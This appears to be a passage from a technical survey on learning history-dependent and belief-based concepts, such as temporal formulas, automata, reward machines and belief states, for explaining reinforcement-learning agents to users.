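*LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) defines the basic learning problem. The input is a set of positive traces and a set of negative ones, and the output is the smallest formula that is true of all the positive traces and none of the negative ones. The size of a formula is the number of concepts and operators in it, so F touching-key has size 2.

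One way to solve the problem is to build all formulas of size 1, then size 2, and so on, and test each one. For each formula, the program stores one bit per step of a trace, which shows whether the formula is true at that step. If the agent touches the key at the third of five steps, touching-key is 00100. X touching-key shifts these bits left, giving 01000, and F touching-key is 11100. The first bit shows whether the whole trace satisfies the formula. If two formulas produce the same bits on all the traces, the program keeps only one of them.

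The number of formulas still grows exponentially, and the problem is NP-complete even for restricted kinds of formula. Bathie and colleagues found it hard to get much beyond size 8 this way. At that point, their program, Bolt, stops building new temporal formulas and only combines the existing ones with "and" and "or". Bolt was more than 100 times faster than earlier tools on over 70% of the benchmark problems, and its formulas were no larger than theirs in 98% of cases.

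Several formulas can fit the same labels, so even a faster search may return one the user did not mean. If the trajectories that touched the key are exactly the ones that went through the lower half of the room, F touching-key and F lower-half fit the labels equally well and have the same size. To tell them apart, the learner needs a trajectory that satisfies only one of them, such as one that crosses the lower half without touching the key.

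*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents a learner that looks for such trajectories. The learner keeps all the formulas up to a certain size that fit the labels so far, picks two of them and finds a trajectory that satisfies only one. The user labels this trajectory, which rules out one of the two formulas and often many others. If no such trajectory exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops one without asking the user.

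In their example, a delivery robot should follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one point the learner has the simpler rule that a delivery must come at some time after every pickup. It shows the user the sequence pickup, pickup, delivery, which the simpler rule allows. The user rejects the sequence, and this rules out the simpler rule. The learner needed 16 labels to find the correct formula with a hint about deliveries, and 20 without it.

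Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 formulas, 16 of them in small standard environments that included DoorKey. When the learner compared all the remaining candidates, it always found the right formula. After ten initial traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels when its queries could use any sequence of events, and 2.5 when they were limited to sequences possible in the environment. The limited queries required fewer labels partly because the learner didn't have to distinguish between formulas that differ only on impossible sequences.

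These numbers are far below the thousands of labels that state classifiers needed, but the learner was given correct values for all the state concepts, as well as the size of the right formula to within one symbol. The labels also came from a program that made no mistakes, which matters because a single wrong label could permanently eliminate the formula the user had in mind.

A final test can guard against this. If the developers draw P new trajectories at random and the user agrees with the classifier on all of them, then with confidence 1 − δ its error rate is at most

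ln(1/δ) / P

With 100 trajectories and 95% confidence, the limit is about 3%. It applies only to trajectories sampled the same way as these 100, so we would learn little from a test on ordinary play about the unusual course of action in a user's foil.

### Learning an automaton

An automaton can be learned from the same yes-or-no labels, but researchers usually take the labels from the task. Christoffersen and colleagues labeled each trajectory by whether the agent earned a reward. Their algorithm, AutRL, collects trajectories, fits a small automaton that predicts these labels, and gives the agent the automaton's current state along with its own. The agent then learns with an ordinary method that has no memory.

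One of the tasks used to test AutRL is a hallway of ten cells in which the agent must go to the right end and then to the left end. In every cell, the best action is "right" until the agent has touched the right end and "left" afterwards. AutRL needed fewer samples than a recurrent network in this task and in the others, including a grid where 10% of successes went unrewarded and 10% of actions had random results.

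In one run of the hallway task, the automaton misclassified some trajectories but still contained enough information for the best policy, much as LICORICE's Pong agents played well with wrong concepts. AutRL's automata also take the agent's raw states and actions as input, so their internal states have no names, and a person would have to work out that one of them means "has been to the right end". Automata that take the user's own state concepts as input are easier to interpret, because the events that cause each change of internal state have familiar names.

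In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) learn an automaton for a hidden event that nobody labels directly. In their main example, an agent treats a patient by moving around a grid with four gene sites. If it visits sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order, even with other visits in between, the patient's condition permanently changes. Symptoms tend to get worse before the change and improve after it. The agent sees the symptoms but not whether the change has happened.

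The researchers give the learner two *markers*. A worsening of symptoms can occur only before the change, and an improvement without medicine can occur only after it. Each marker labels the prefix just before it. Because the change is permanent, one label also covers other prefixes. If the change had not happened by step 30, it had not happened by step 10 either, and if it had happened by step 40, it had also happened by step 60. Only the steps between the last worsening and the first improvement without medicine remain uncertain.

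Whenever an episode contradicts the current automaton, a logic solver looks for a new one that fits all the stored evidence. It tries automata with one state, then two, and so on, and takes the first that works. In all 50 training runs, the learner ended with the correct five-state automaton, after an average of 2.2 revisions. In a second task, about traffic lights, its automata had seven states and differed from the correct one only on sequences that could not continue.

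These experiments also show that a short window of recent states helps much less than the learned automaton. In the treatment task, the agent with the automaton reached an average return of 83.6, compared with 38.1 for a network given the last four steps and 10.6 for a similar network given only the current step.

This method depends heavily on the markers. Someone has to know that a symptom can never improve by itself before the change, and a single exception would force the solver to build an automaton that fits a false fact. Many of a user's concepts have no such marker. For example, touching a key may have no visible consequence until the agent reaches a door.

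### False events stay in memory

Both formulas and automata usually rely on state classifiers, and a concept about the past makes the errors of those classifiers worse. Suppose the classifier for "touching the key" gives a false alarm in 0.3% of states, and these errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a trajectory of T states in which the agent never touches the key is

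1 − 0.997ᵀ

The chance of at least one false alarm is about 26% over 100 states and 78% over 500. After a false alarm, "has touched the key" stays true until the end of the episode, whereas a wrong value of "touching the key" usually disappears in the next state. A single missed detection of the platform makes "has never left the platform" false for the rest of the episode.

Requiring two detections in a row would remove most independent errors, but neighboring states look alike, so they probably cause the same mistake. The requirement could also miss an event that lasts only one step.

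Parac and colleagues study this problem for *reward machines*, automata that also output rewards. In their example, an agent in an office building must go to the coffee machine and then to the office. The reward machine has one state for "no coffee yet", another for "has had coffee", and a third for "done". Most earlier methods for learning reward machines assume perfect event detectors, so any detector error can lead to an incorrect reward machine. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) makes a similar criticism about noise in the rewards.

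The method of Parac and colleagues, Prob-IRM, works with the probability that each event took place, given the sensor readings. It writes the machine as a set of logical rules and looks for the set with the lowest score:

score = length of the rules + penalties for the traces they fail to explain

The search gives more weight to traces with less uncertainty. The learner can leave a doubtful trace unexplained if explaining it would require too many extra rules. When the agent uses the machine, it keeps a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents with handwritten machines and better than a recurrent network. In an explanation, the system could also use these probabilities to tell the user that the robot has *probably* had its coffee.

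### When a label covers the whole trajectory

A user who watches a clip can easily say whether the agent touched the key, but marking the exact step takes more effort. If the clip has only a yes-or-no label, the learner has to infer when the concept became true.

For a concept that stays true once it becomes true, such as "has touched the key", a "no" from the user gives much more information than a "yes". A "no" for a 100-step trajectory means the concept was false for every prefix of it, while a "yes" means only that the concept was true at the end. After a "yes", the system can find the step at which the concept became true by asking about shorter prefixes. It asks whether the agent had touched the key by step 50, then by step 25 or 75, and so on. Seven such questions are enough for 100 steps if the user makes no mistakes. This search does not work for "is circling", because a "no" at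 step 50 would not rule out an earlier lap.

Alternatively, the system can leave the timing to the learner. In *multiple-instance learning*, each training example is a bag of items with one label for the whole bag. Early and colleagues apply this to trajectories: the bag is the trajectory, the items are its steps, and the label is the total reward. They want to learn what people value from scores for whole trajectories. A score may depend on order or on what the person remembers, so they include a hidden state h that summarizes the past:

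total = Σ_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), where h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t)

The training data include neither the reward for each step nor the hidden state. The learner has to find functions R and δ, and a starting value for h, that produce total rewards matching the observed totals.

The researchers tested this on five tasks, each with a fact missing from the state:

- In **Timer**, the treasure costs 1 point per step for the first 50 steps and earns 1 point per step after that.
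- In **Moving**, the treasure zone slides left and right.
- In **Key**, the agent has to visit the key zone before the treasure is worth anything.
- In **Charger**, the treasure is worth more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone.
- In **Lunar Lander**, a spacecraft should spend 50 steps on a landing pad and then take off and hover.

They compared a network without memory with three versions of the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and overwrites. The first LSTM predicts only the total reward, from its final hidden state. The researchers estimate each step's reward from how much adding that step changes the predicted total. The second LSTM predicts a reward at every step and adds these up during training. The third also passes the current state and action directly to the part that predicts the reward, so the hidden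 state only needs to store information about the past.

The results for Key, as average squared errors over ten training runs, were:

| Model | Error in the total | Error per step |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM, predicts only the total | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM, predicts each step | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| LSTM, predicts each step and sees it directly | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The model that predicted total reward best was almost as bad as the network without memory at identifying which steps earned it. The difference was extreme in Timer, where the LSTM that predicted only the total had an error of 3.2 for the total and 101.8 per step, while the one that predicted each step had errors of 7.3 and 0.26. A good score on labels for whole trajectories is therefore no evidence that a model has the timing right, so a developer has to test the timing on some trajectories with labels for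 individual steps.

The third LSTM was the best overall, and its hidden state was also the easiest to interpret. The researchers limited it to two numbers so that they could plot it. In Key, the points for "has the key" and "does not have the key" formed separate groups, each split by the side of the room where the agent had started. In Timer, the points lay along a curve that followed the time, with a gap around step 50. In Charger, the researchers fed in hand-designed trajectories and could read the charge level from the hidden state's path, even when the agent moved in and out of the charging zone.

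They also trained agents on the learned rewards and hidden states. Agents that used the third LSTM came closest to the performance of agents given the correct rewards and hidden states, and did better than them in Timer and Lunar Lander. Early and colleagues suggest that some errors in the learned reward may have made the task easier to learn.

Training was less reliable in Lunar Lander. Many networks got stuck at the same level of error, often because they predicted negative rewards in a task that has none. The reported results cover only the best five of ten. In the other four tasks, the researchers swapped some labels between trajectories to imitate human error. With one exception, the third LSTM remained more accurate than the network without memory trained on perfect labels until at least 30% of the LSTM's labels were swapped.

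### From rewards to concepts

Early and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards, and its hidden state came to represent "has the key" only because the reward depended on it. If the treasure had been worth the same with or without the key, the reward totals would have contained no information about the key, and training would not have led the network to remember it. To learn a concept that may not affect the reward, a system needs labels for the concept itself.

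The general design still applies. A recurrent network can produce a probability p_t at each step that the event happens there, and training can compare the label with a combination of these probabilities. A sum makes sense for rewards but not for a yes-or-no concept, which is true if the event happened at least once. If the steps are treated as independent, the probability of that is

P(yes) = 1 − Π_t (1 − p_t)

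Training then uses the result of each step, as it does for the two better LSTMs. The formula's value after each step gives the concept's probability for the prefix ending there.

But the concept version will likely need more labels. The total in Key gives the number of steps the agent spent in the treasure zone after it had the key, which can be anything from 0 to almost 100, while a "yes" is a single bit. A network can also fit yes-or-no labels more easily with the wrong event. If agents that touch the key nearly always go through a certain doorway first, the network can treat going through the doorway as the event and still get all the labels right.

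The experiments had another advantage that a real system would lack. The 5,000 trajectories for Key came from random movement, which seldom leads from the key to the treasure, so the researchers selected trajectories such that at most a quarter had no key and half reached the treasure with it. They did this using the correct value of the concept the network was supposed to discover. A system learning a new concept from a user could not balance its examples this way until it had some labels.

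A hidden state also has no name. Early and colleagues could recognize the groups of points because they colored the points by the true key status. A system working with a user would need a few labeled prefixes to connect a group to a word. A program supplied the labels in these experiments. The researchers point out that people find it easier to compare two trajectories, or to call one good or bad, than to give an exact total. Asking a yes-or-no question about a concept at least avoids that difficulty.

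### Labels from video models

A vision-language model could provide the missing times. *Capek 0.5* (2026) describes a robot model trained, among other tasks, to find an event in a video and predict when it starts and ends. Those two times are enough to label every prefix of the video. "Is picking up the cup" is true of prefixes that end during the event, and "has picked up the cup" is true of those that end once it is over.

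*NeuS-QA* (2025) combines a video model with temporal logic. It treats a video's sampled frames as the states of a probabilistic automaton and calculates the probability that the video satisfies a formula. If the question is what a woman adds to a bowl after pouring in hot water and yogurt, the formula expresses the order of events, and the calculation finds the part of the video where they occur in that order. Because the method uses probabilities, one doubtful frame does not determine the answer, but a consistent mistake by the video model still would.

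Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *Video2STL*, turn a video into formulas that a robot can use. A vision-language model first lists the events in the video in order, using a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary for handling objects has eleven predicates, including Near, Grasped and Static. If the video shows something important that the vocabulary cannot express, the model must report a missing concept rather than invent one. The model then writes formulas from this list alone, such as one for an object that moves toward the goal, reaches it and then stays still.

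The formulas do not specify how close "near" is or how much time may pass between two events. The system fits these values to 70% of a set of successful robot trajectories and uses the other 30% to discard formulas that do not fit. This allows a video of a person to define a task for a robot with a different body. Across four tasks, robots trained with the formulas completed the task at some point in 85.8% of episodes, compared with 81.5% for robots trained with the tasks' own rewards.

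These success rates do not measure whether the event lists were correct or whether people would agree with the fitted meaning of "near". The filter also uses only successful trajectories, so it can remove a formula that those trajectories violate, but not one that is true of failures as well, such as "the object always stays on the table" in a task where nothing ever falls off. To remove those formulas, the system would need trajectories in which the robot did something else.

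## Concepts when the agent or the user cannot see the whole state

A classifier needs an agent's observation history to tell whether the agent has touched the key, and it can also need that history for a concept about the present, such as "the door is locked." A robot whose camera shows only a closed door cannot see whether it is locked, but the robot may have learned something about the lock earlier, for instance by pulling the handle and finding that the door stayed shut. For the lock, the history often supports only a probability instead of a yes or no.

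### Facts that are out of view

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest learning a concept from observation histories if the agent sees only part of the state, or if the user sees something different from the agent. They don't test this suggestion either.

If the agent cannot see the fact, the classifier takes the whole observation history:

h_t = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, o_t)

This has the same form as the prefixes in the previous section, with observations in place of states, so the same sequence classifiers can process it. The labels may come from a simulator's full state, but the classifier cannot use that state as input because the robot will not have it later.

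If the agent can see a fact that the user cannot, the difficulty is getting accurate labels. Suppose an electronic lock sends its status to the robot, while the user sees only the door. The classifier can read the signal, but a user who labels pictures of the door has to guess whether it is locked. A classifier trained on those guesses learns when people think a door is locked rather than when it is.

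The user may also see things the agent cannot, such as a bolt on the far side of the door. The user's labels are then correct, but the classifier has to predict them from the agent's history.

A single frame shows a ball's position x but not its velocity. Two frames taken Δt apart show that the velocity is approximately (x_t − x_{t−1})/Δt. Velocity is part of the current state, so a classifier for "the ball is moving left" needs only the last few frames.

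| Situation | Example | Classifier's input | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cannot see the fact | Lock inside a door | Full observation history | Simulator, or a later inspection |
| Agent can see it, user cannot | Lock's status signal | Agent's current observation | The lock itself |
| User can see it, agent cannot | Bolt on the user's side | Agent's observation history | The user |
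| One frame leaves it out | Direction of a ball | Last few frames | Simulator, or a person watching the clip |

A few recent observations are not always enough for control. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, trained two simulated humanoid robots to walk with incomplete sensor readings. A network given the last eight observations outperformed earlier published results for networks given only one, but on one robot it received less reward than the recurrent networks, which can retain information for longer.

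### From a history to a probability

The *belief* b_t is a probability distribution over the possible current states, given the observation history:

b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t)

After each action a and new observation o′, the belief changes in two steps:

```
predict   b̄(s′) = Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)
correct   b′(s′) = O(o′ | s′, a) · b̄(s′) / Σ_x O(o′ | x, a) · b̄(x)
```

T gives the probability of each next state, and O gives the probability of an observation in that state. The prediction step accounts for what the action may have changed. The correction step gives more weight to states in which the observation is likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) disclose in *Belief-State Engine* that an earlier version of their algorithm left out the prediction step, which gives wrong beliefs in any task where the state can change.

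The probability of a concept follows from the belief. Splitting it over the possible states gives

P(c | h) = Σ_s P(c | s, h) · P(s | h) = Σ_s c(s) · b(s)

The second step works because c depends only on the state. Once the state is known, the history adds no information about c, so P(c | s, h) is the state classifier's output, 1 or 0. The probability that the door is locked is therefore the sum of the beliefs in all the states where it is locked. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum for facts such as whether an online tool is working.

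The state alone does not determine whether "has touched the key" is true, so the belief has to cover pairs of a state and a memory, where the memory can be the current state of an automaton.

Suppose a robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that a door is locked. An attempt to open a locked door always fails, and an attempt to open an unlocked one fails 20% of the time because the gripper slips. Pulling the handle does not change the lock, so the prediction step has no effect, and the correction gives:

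```
after one failure    (0.5 × 1)  / (0.5 × 1  + 0.5 × 0.2)   = 0.83
after two failures   (0.83 × 1) / (0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × 0.2)  = 0.96
```

Each failure multiplies the odds of "locked" by 5, since failure is five times as likely when the door is locked as when it is unlocked. If there were a 10% chance that somebody unlocked a locked door between the two attempts, the prediction step would lower the probability of "locked" from 0.83 to 0.75, and the second failure would then raise it to 0.94.

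The result also depends on why an unlocked door fails to open. If 20% of unlocked doors are jammed and fail every time, the second failure adds no information, and the probability stays at 83%. A robot that tells a user 96% is assuming that its failures are independent.

A developer who cannot write down T and O can train a history classifier directly. With enough labeled histories and a standard loss for probabilities, the classifier learns how often the door was locked after histories like the current one. The training data should come from an agent that sees no more than the robot does. If a person who can see the lock steers the robot during training, their decision to walk away from the door is evidence that the door is locked. The classifier would learn to use this evidence, and would then overestimate the chance that the door is locked when the robot walks away for other reasons.

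### "The door is locked" and "the robot believes the door is locked"

"The door is locked" is a concept about the world that explains why an action fails, while "the robot believes the door is locked" is a concept about the agent that explains why it chose as it did. An explanation that confuses the two can mislead the user even if every classifier works as intended.

Suppose the robot is delivering a parcel, fails twice to open a door, and takes a long corridor instead. The door was unlocked, but the gripper slipped both times. The robot now assigns a probability above 0.9 to the door being locked, and the explanation system treats any probability above 0.9 as true. When the user asks why the robot did not go through the door, the system answers that the door was locked. The user may then look for a key. A user who has just walked through the door will probably conclude that the explanation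 was made up.

A better answer is that after two failed attempts to open the door, the robot estimated a 96% chance that it was locked. This is true whether or not the door is locked, and the user learns what to fix. The user also learns about the failed attempts. They may not have seen them, which may be why they expected the robot to use the door.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose the door really is locked, but the robot never tried it and took the corridor to pass a charging station. If the explanation system can look up the lock in the simulator, it may give the locked door as the reason the robot took the corridor. That reason is false even though the door is locked, and the user may start relying on the robot to recognize locked doors from a distance.

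"The robot believes" can refer to what the robot's history supports or to what the robot actually believes. The 0.96 is the probability an ideal reasoner would work out from that history. A robot without memory would keep pulling the handle forever, and it would be wrong to say it was 96% sure of anything. To explain the robot's choice, we need the belief it actually holds, if it holds one.

Even a correct belief may not determine the choice. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the language model gpt-oss-20b play a text version of DoorKey in which it could see the whole grid. In three failures that they describe, the model moved into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the direction was blocked. They measure this kind of inconsistency with

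R = max over a′ of E[V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

Here a is the chosen action, V(s, a) is how much the model appears to value the state that the action leads to, and E is the average over the belief. R is zero if the model chose the best action given its belief.

The researchers estimated the belief with probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Over 3,194 decisions, the average R was 0.47 when the model had to answer at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned. The estimated belief became less certain as the model reasoned, so greater certainty about the state does not explain why its choices became more consistent.

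R is only a rough measure, because Okcu and colleagues inferred V from the model's own moves. Their value model predicted 45% of new moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Nothing in the grid was hidden, so the experiment shows a gap between belief and action but doesn't test how well the model handles partial observability.

### What a cutoff throws away

Most of the explanations described so far use concepts that are true or false. The simplest way to get these from a belief is to choose a probability cutoff and count a concept as true above it.

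The loss is easy to calculate in the Tiger problem, a standard test of planning with hidden states. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the other door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door costs 100. Listening costs 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. If the agent starts with no information and hears the tiger on the left once, its belief in "left" is 0.85. If it hears the tiger there twice, its belief is 0.97. The expected value of opening the right door is:

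```
after one growl     0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5
after two growls    0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = +6.7
```

With a cutoff of 0.8, "the agent believes the tiger is on the left" is true in both cases, although the agent should listen again in the first and open the door in the second. The concept therefore cannot explain why the agent listened again. A cutoff of 0.91, where opening the door breaks even, would separate the two cases. But that cutoff depends on the rewards in this task, and another decision about the same fact would need a different one.

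A robot that has never tried the door has a belief of 0.5 that it is locked, and one that has just seen somebody walk through it has a belief near 0. Both values fall below the cutoff, so "believes the door is locked" is false for both robots. If the system also had the concept "believes the door is unlocked", it could check whether both concepts are false and, if so, tell the user that the robot does not know.

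Cutoffs can also make a set of concepts contradict each other. If a key is equally likely to be in any of three drawers, the belief for each drawer is 1/3 and all three concepts come out false, even though the robot is certain that one of the drawers holds the key. For the same reason, a system cannot find the probability of two concepts together by multiplying their separate probabilities. It has to add up the belief in the states where both are true. (A cutoff can also break a symbolic model, since two beliefs on the same side of it may end up on different sides after the same action and observation.)

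The damage lasts longer if the agent itself stores the cut value. Liao and colleagues describe language-model agents that note "API X failed" after a few timeouts, even though the service may only have been limiting their requests. The agent then treats the failure as a fact and avoids the service, so it never makes the observation that would correct the note.

A classifier's uncertainty about a concept is different from the agent's uncertainty about the state. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's model contains the exact state of the game, so a classifier output of 0.6 for "skull on the left" reflects uncertainty in the explanation system. An explanation that described the agent as unsure about the skull would be wrong.

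### Beliefs inside recurrent policies

Many agents that act on partial observations use a recurrent network and never calculate a belief explicitly. Several studies have looked for an implicit belief in the network's hidden state.

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of each action in tasks that included a maze with a T-shaped end and a hike over continuous terrain. Because they knew the rules of each task, they could calculate the correct belief, or approximate it with a large set of sampled states. They then estimated the mutual information between the belief and the network's hidden state, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

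The mutual information rose during training, and networks that reached higher values tended to earn more reward. Mutual information fell for parts of the state irrelevant to the task. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, likewise found belief-like representations in recurrent networks that had learned only to predict reward.

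The fall in mutual information matters as much for explanations as the rise, because a user may ask about a fact that has no bearing on the reward, and the network may have discarded the information it once held about that fact. Mutual information also shows only that the hidden state and the belief are related, and does not provide a classifier for reading the belief from the hidden state.

Theoretical work suggests that a simple classifier may sometimes be enough. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear recurrent filter can reproduce the belief exactly, in logarithmic form, if each action has one certain outcome. In the locked-door example, the log odds start at 0 and each failure adds ln 5 (about 1.61), so a memory that only adds is sufficient. The proof shows what such a network can represent,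 but a trained network may learn something else.

*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) gives an argument for transformers, the networks behind most language models. The probability of the next observation is a linear function of the belief. If b is the probability that the door is locked, the next attempt fails with probability

b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.2 + 0.8b

If a network stores its belief in order to predict observations, a linear probe should therefore be able to read that belief. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the network stores a belief, so a linear readout still has to be found empirically.

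Leeftink and colleagues argue that a recurrent policy needs only what the best action depends on, not the full belief. In their setting, that is how the future cost would change if the state were slightly different. Suppose the robot should take the corridor if the door is locked or if the room behind it is full. Its memory then only has to record that the corridor is better, so it may not contain the answer to the user's question about the lock.

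The researchers tested six kinds of recurrent network on a simple model of a nerve cell, in which the agent had only incomplete readings of the voltage. A linear model could recover most of the true state from the hidden state, with an R² between 0.81 and 0.96, where 1 would be perfect. So these networks kept information about much more than the next action, but the task had few variables and no obviously irrelevant ones to discard.

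*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends an earlier theorem to agents that see only part of the state and choose some of their actions at random. The basic method offers the agent a choice of goals instead of looking inside its network. In the door example, one goal might be for at most k of the next n attempts to fail, and the other for more than k to fail. The agent's first action shows which goal it is pursuing, and the value of k at which it switches gives an estimate of the failure rate.

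The theorem requires an agent that is close to optimal on a very large family of such goals. It recovers a model of how the world behaves, which is necessary for updating beliefs, but not the agent's belief at a particular moment.

### Agents that calculate a belief explicitly

If an agent calculates its belief outside the network, the explanation system can read that belief directly. Researchers proposed several such agents in 2026, but they tested the agents' performance, not whether people understood or predicted the agents' decisions better.

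Chattopadhayay and Halder's program calculates the belief with the two-step update and gives a language model only the resulting probabilities, not the history, so two histories that lead to the same belief produce the same prompt. This helps with explanation because the past can influence the decision only through numbers that the user could inspect. The program also flags any observation that should have been impossible, which warns the operator that the program's model of the task may be wrong. It does not explain how the language model gets from the probabilities to an action.

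In the Tiger problem, GPT-4o chose the safe door in 38 of 40 episodes (95%) when it received the calculated belief. It did so in 32 of 40 (80%) both when it received only the latest observation and when it tracked its belief in free text. In both of these versions, it opened a door immediately every time. The difference is plausible but uncertain, because a separate run with the calculated belief succeeded in 21 of 25 episodes (84%).

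The second task was a simulated attack on a network of six machines, each either vulnerable or secured. Average returns were −2.8 with the calculated belief, 7.9 with free text and −5.4 with the latest observation alone, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports better returns with the calculated belief in both tasks. It also describes the belief as auditable, but the experiments did not have anyone audit it.

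Liao and colleagues' system, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions about each fact along with a number for each. In a benchmark of household tasks written in text, it completed 59% of the tasks, compared with 54% for the best competing memory system and 29% for a version of BeliefMem that stored single conclusions. When an observation supports a conclusion with strength Δ, the stored number p becomes

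p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

If the number for "locked" is 0.7 and a failed attempt has strength 0.7, the new number is 0.91. This rule ignores how likely the failure would have been with an unlocked door. If the gripper always failed, whether or not the door was locked, a correct update would leave the belief unchanged, but this rule would still raise it. Liao and colleagues state that the numbers are confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities. They may work well for ranking conclusions, but an explanation that presented 0.91 as "a 91% chance" would misinform the user.

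*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) gives a policy both a running estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. In the test task, the agent receives noisy readings of a hidden value that is either +1 or −1, and at each step it can guess the value or take a small penalty to wait. The noise level varies between episodes, and the agent has to infer it.

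The policy with the uncertainty measure earned an average of 0.919, and an otherwise similar policy with a single summary earned 0.924. When the readings were noisier than in training, the first policy earned 0.650 and the second 0.643. Both differences are small compared with the variation over three training runs. Still, the two summaries could support an explanation that a yes-or-no concept cannot, such as that the agent waited because its readings were inconsistent.

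## Keeping transitions defined over the current state

A symbolic model describes actions in terms of what is true now, using preconditions such as switch-on. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that the same kind of model can handle concepts about the past, such as whether an event happened ten steps ago. Their argument works for preconditions and costs, which are all that their explanations use. A model that also predicts what will be true after an action often needs extra propositions to record part of the past.

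### What the symbolic model has to match

The symbolic model only has to be accurate near the user's question. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore choose a region Ŝ, a set of states around the agent's plan and the user's foil. A symbolic model is a *local symbolic approximation* of the agent's own model if two equations hold for every state s in Ŝ and every action a:

```
effects   a_C(C(s)) = C(T(s, a))
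cost      cost_C(C(s), a) = cost(s, a)
```

C(s) is the set of concepts true in state s, T is the agent's transition function, and a_C is the symbolic version of action a. The first equation requires that applying a_C to the current concepts gives the same result as running a in the agent's model and applying the concept classifiers to the resulting state. An action that fails in the agent's model must also fail in the symbolic model, and vice versa. The symbolic goal consists of the concepts that hold in every goal state in the region.

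If the region includes every state that two plans pass through, the plan that is better in the agent's model is also better in the symbolic model. A local model is therefore good enough to compare a plan with a foil.

Sreedharan and colleagues show that a local symbolic approximation always exists when the region and the set of actions are finite. They prove this by giving every state its own concept, but users don't have a word for every state. In practice, the approximation has to use the user's own vocabulary, which may not be enough.

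The effects equation is hard to satisfy because a_C receives only C(s). If two states have the same concepts but the same action leads to different concepts, no symbolic action can predict both results correctly. This can happen even when the results don't depend on the past. Suppose skull-on-left is false in two states of Montezuma's Revenge, but the skull is just out of range in one and far away in the other. After one more step, skull-on-left may be true only in the first.

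### The claim about concepts that depend on the past

Sreedharan and colleagues discuss history in one paragraph of their appendix and don't test it experimentally. They write that if a classifier takes the trajectory or observation history as input, the search for an explanation has to keep track of that history, but the rest of the method stays the same. Their reason is that the concept's symbol is part of the symbolic state, so any transition or cost that depends on the concept can refer to the current symbolic state alone.

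This is correct for preconditions and costs. Suppose a hospital robot may enter a ward only if it has disinfected its gripper since leaving the last one. The classifier uses the history to set the proposition "gripper-clean" to true or false. The precondition for entering is then gripper-clean, regardless of how the classifier determined its value.

The explanation system never has to predict that value from symbols, because it runs the user's proposed foil in the agent's own model and applies the classifiers to the resulting trajectory. Sreedharan and colleagues also say that they are not trying to learn full action models.

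But their claim covers transitions in general, and a transition includes effects. For a history h that continues with action a and next state s′, the effects equation becomes

a_C(C(h)) = C(h, a, s′)

The current propositions and the action must now determine the next value of every concept in the vocabulary, including concepts about the past. This matters when a user wants to predict what would happen next, or when a planner searches for a plan using only the symbolic model.

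### The hidden switch

A version of Sokoban-switch in which the switch cell no longer changes color shows where the claim holds and where it fails. A picture of the grid would not show whether the switch is on, because that depends on whether the player has visited the cell an odd number of times.

Let "enter" be true if the chosen action would move the player onto the switch cell. The model can work this out from the action and the current positions, assuming the vocabulary describes them. The concepts about past visits then change as follows, where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true:

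```
switch-on′      = switch-on XOR enter
visited-once′   = visited-once OR enter
visited-twice′  = visited-twice OR (visited-once AND enter)
```

The prime marks the value after the action, and "once" and "twice" mean at least once and at least twice. The next value of switch-on depends only on its current value and the action, so a single bit is enough, however many visits there have been. The same is true of visited-once, but the next value of visited-twice depends on more than its own current value and the action.

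| Visits so far | switch-on | visited-once | visited-twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | true | false |
| 2 | false | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | true |

Suppose the vocabulary contains visited-twice but neither of the other two. In two games, the player stands next to the switch with the box in the same place. The player has never visited the switch in the first game and has visited it once in the second, but every proposition has the same value in both games. When the player steps onto the switch, visited-twice stays false in the first game and becomes true in the second, so no symbolic action can predict both results.

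Adding visited-once solves the problem. Adding switch-on would too, because as long as visited-twice is false, the switch is on only after exactly one visit. Whether the model can update a concept therefore depends on which other concepts are in the vocabulary. For "visited at least three times", switch-on is not enough, since the switch is off after zero visits and after two.

None of this affects preconditions or costs. If a new rule lowered the cost of pushing only after two visits to the switch, that cost would depend only on visited-twice. The system could correctly attribute a push's high cost to the player not yet having visited the switch twice. But it could not use the symbolic model to tell a player next to the switch whether one more step would make visited-twice true.

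A developer can find gaps in the concept vocabulary by searching sampled trajectories for pairs of histories that have the same concepts and the same action but different concepts afterwards. If both histories end in the same underlying state, the vocabulary is missing something about the past. If they end in different states, it may just lack an ordinary state concept.

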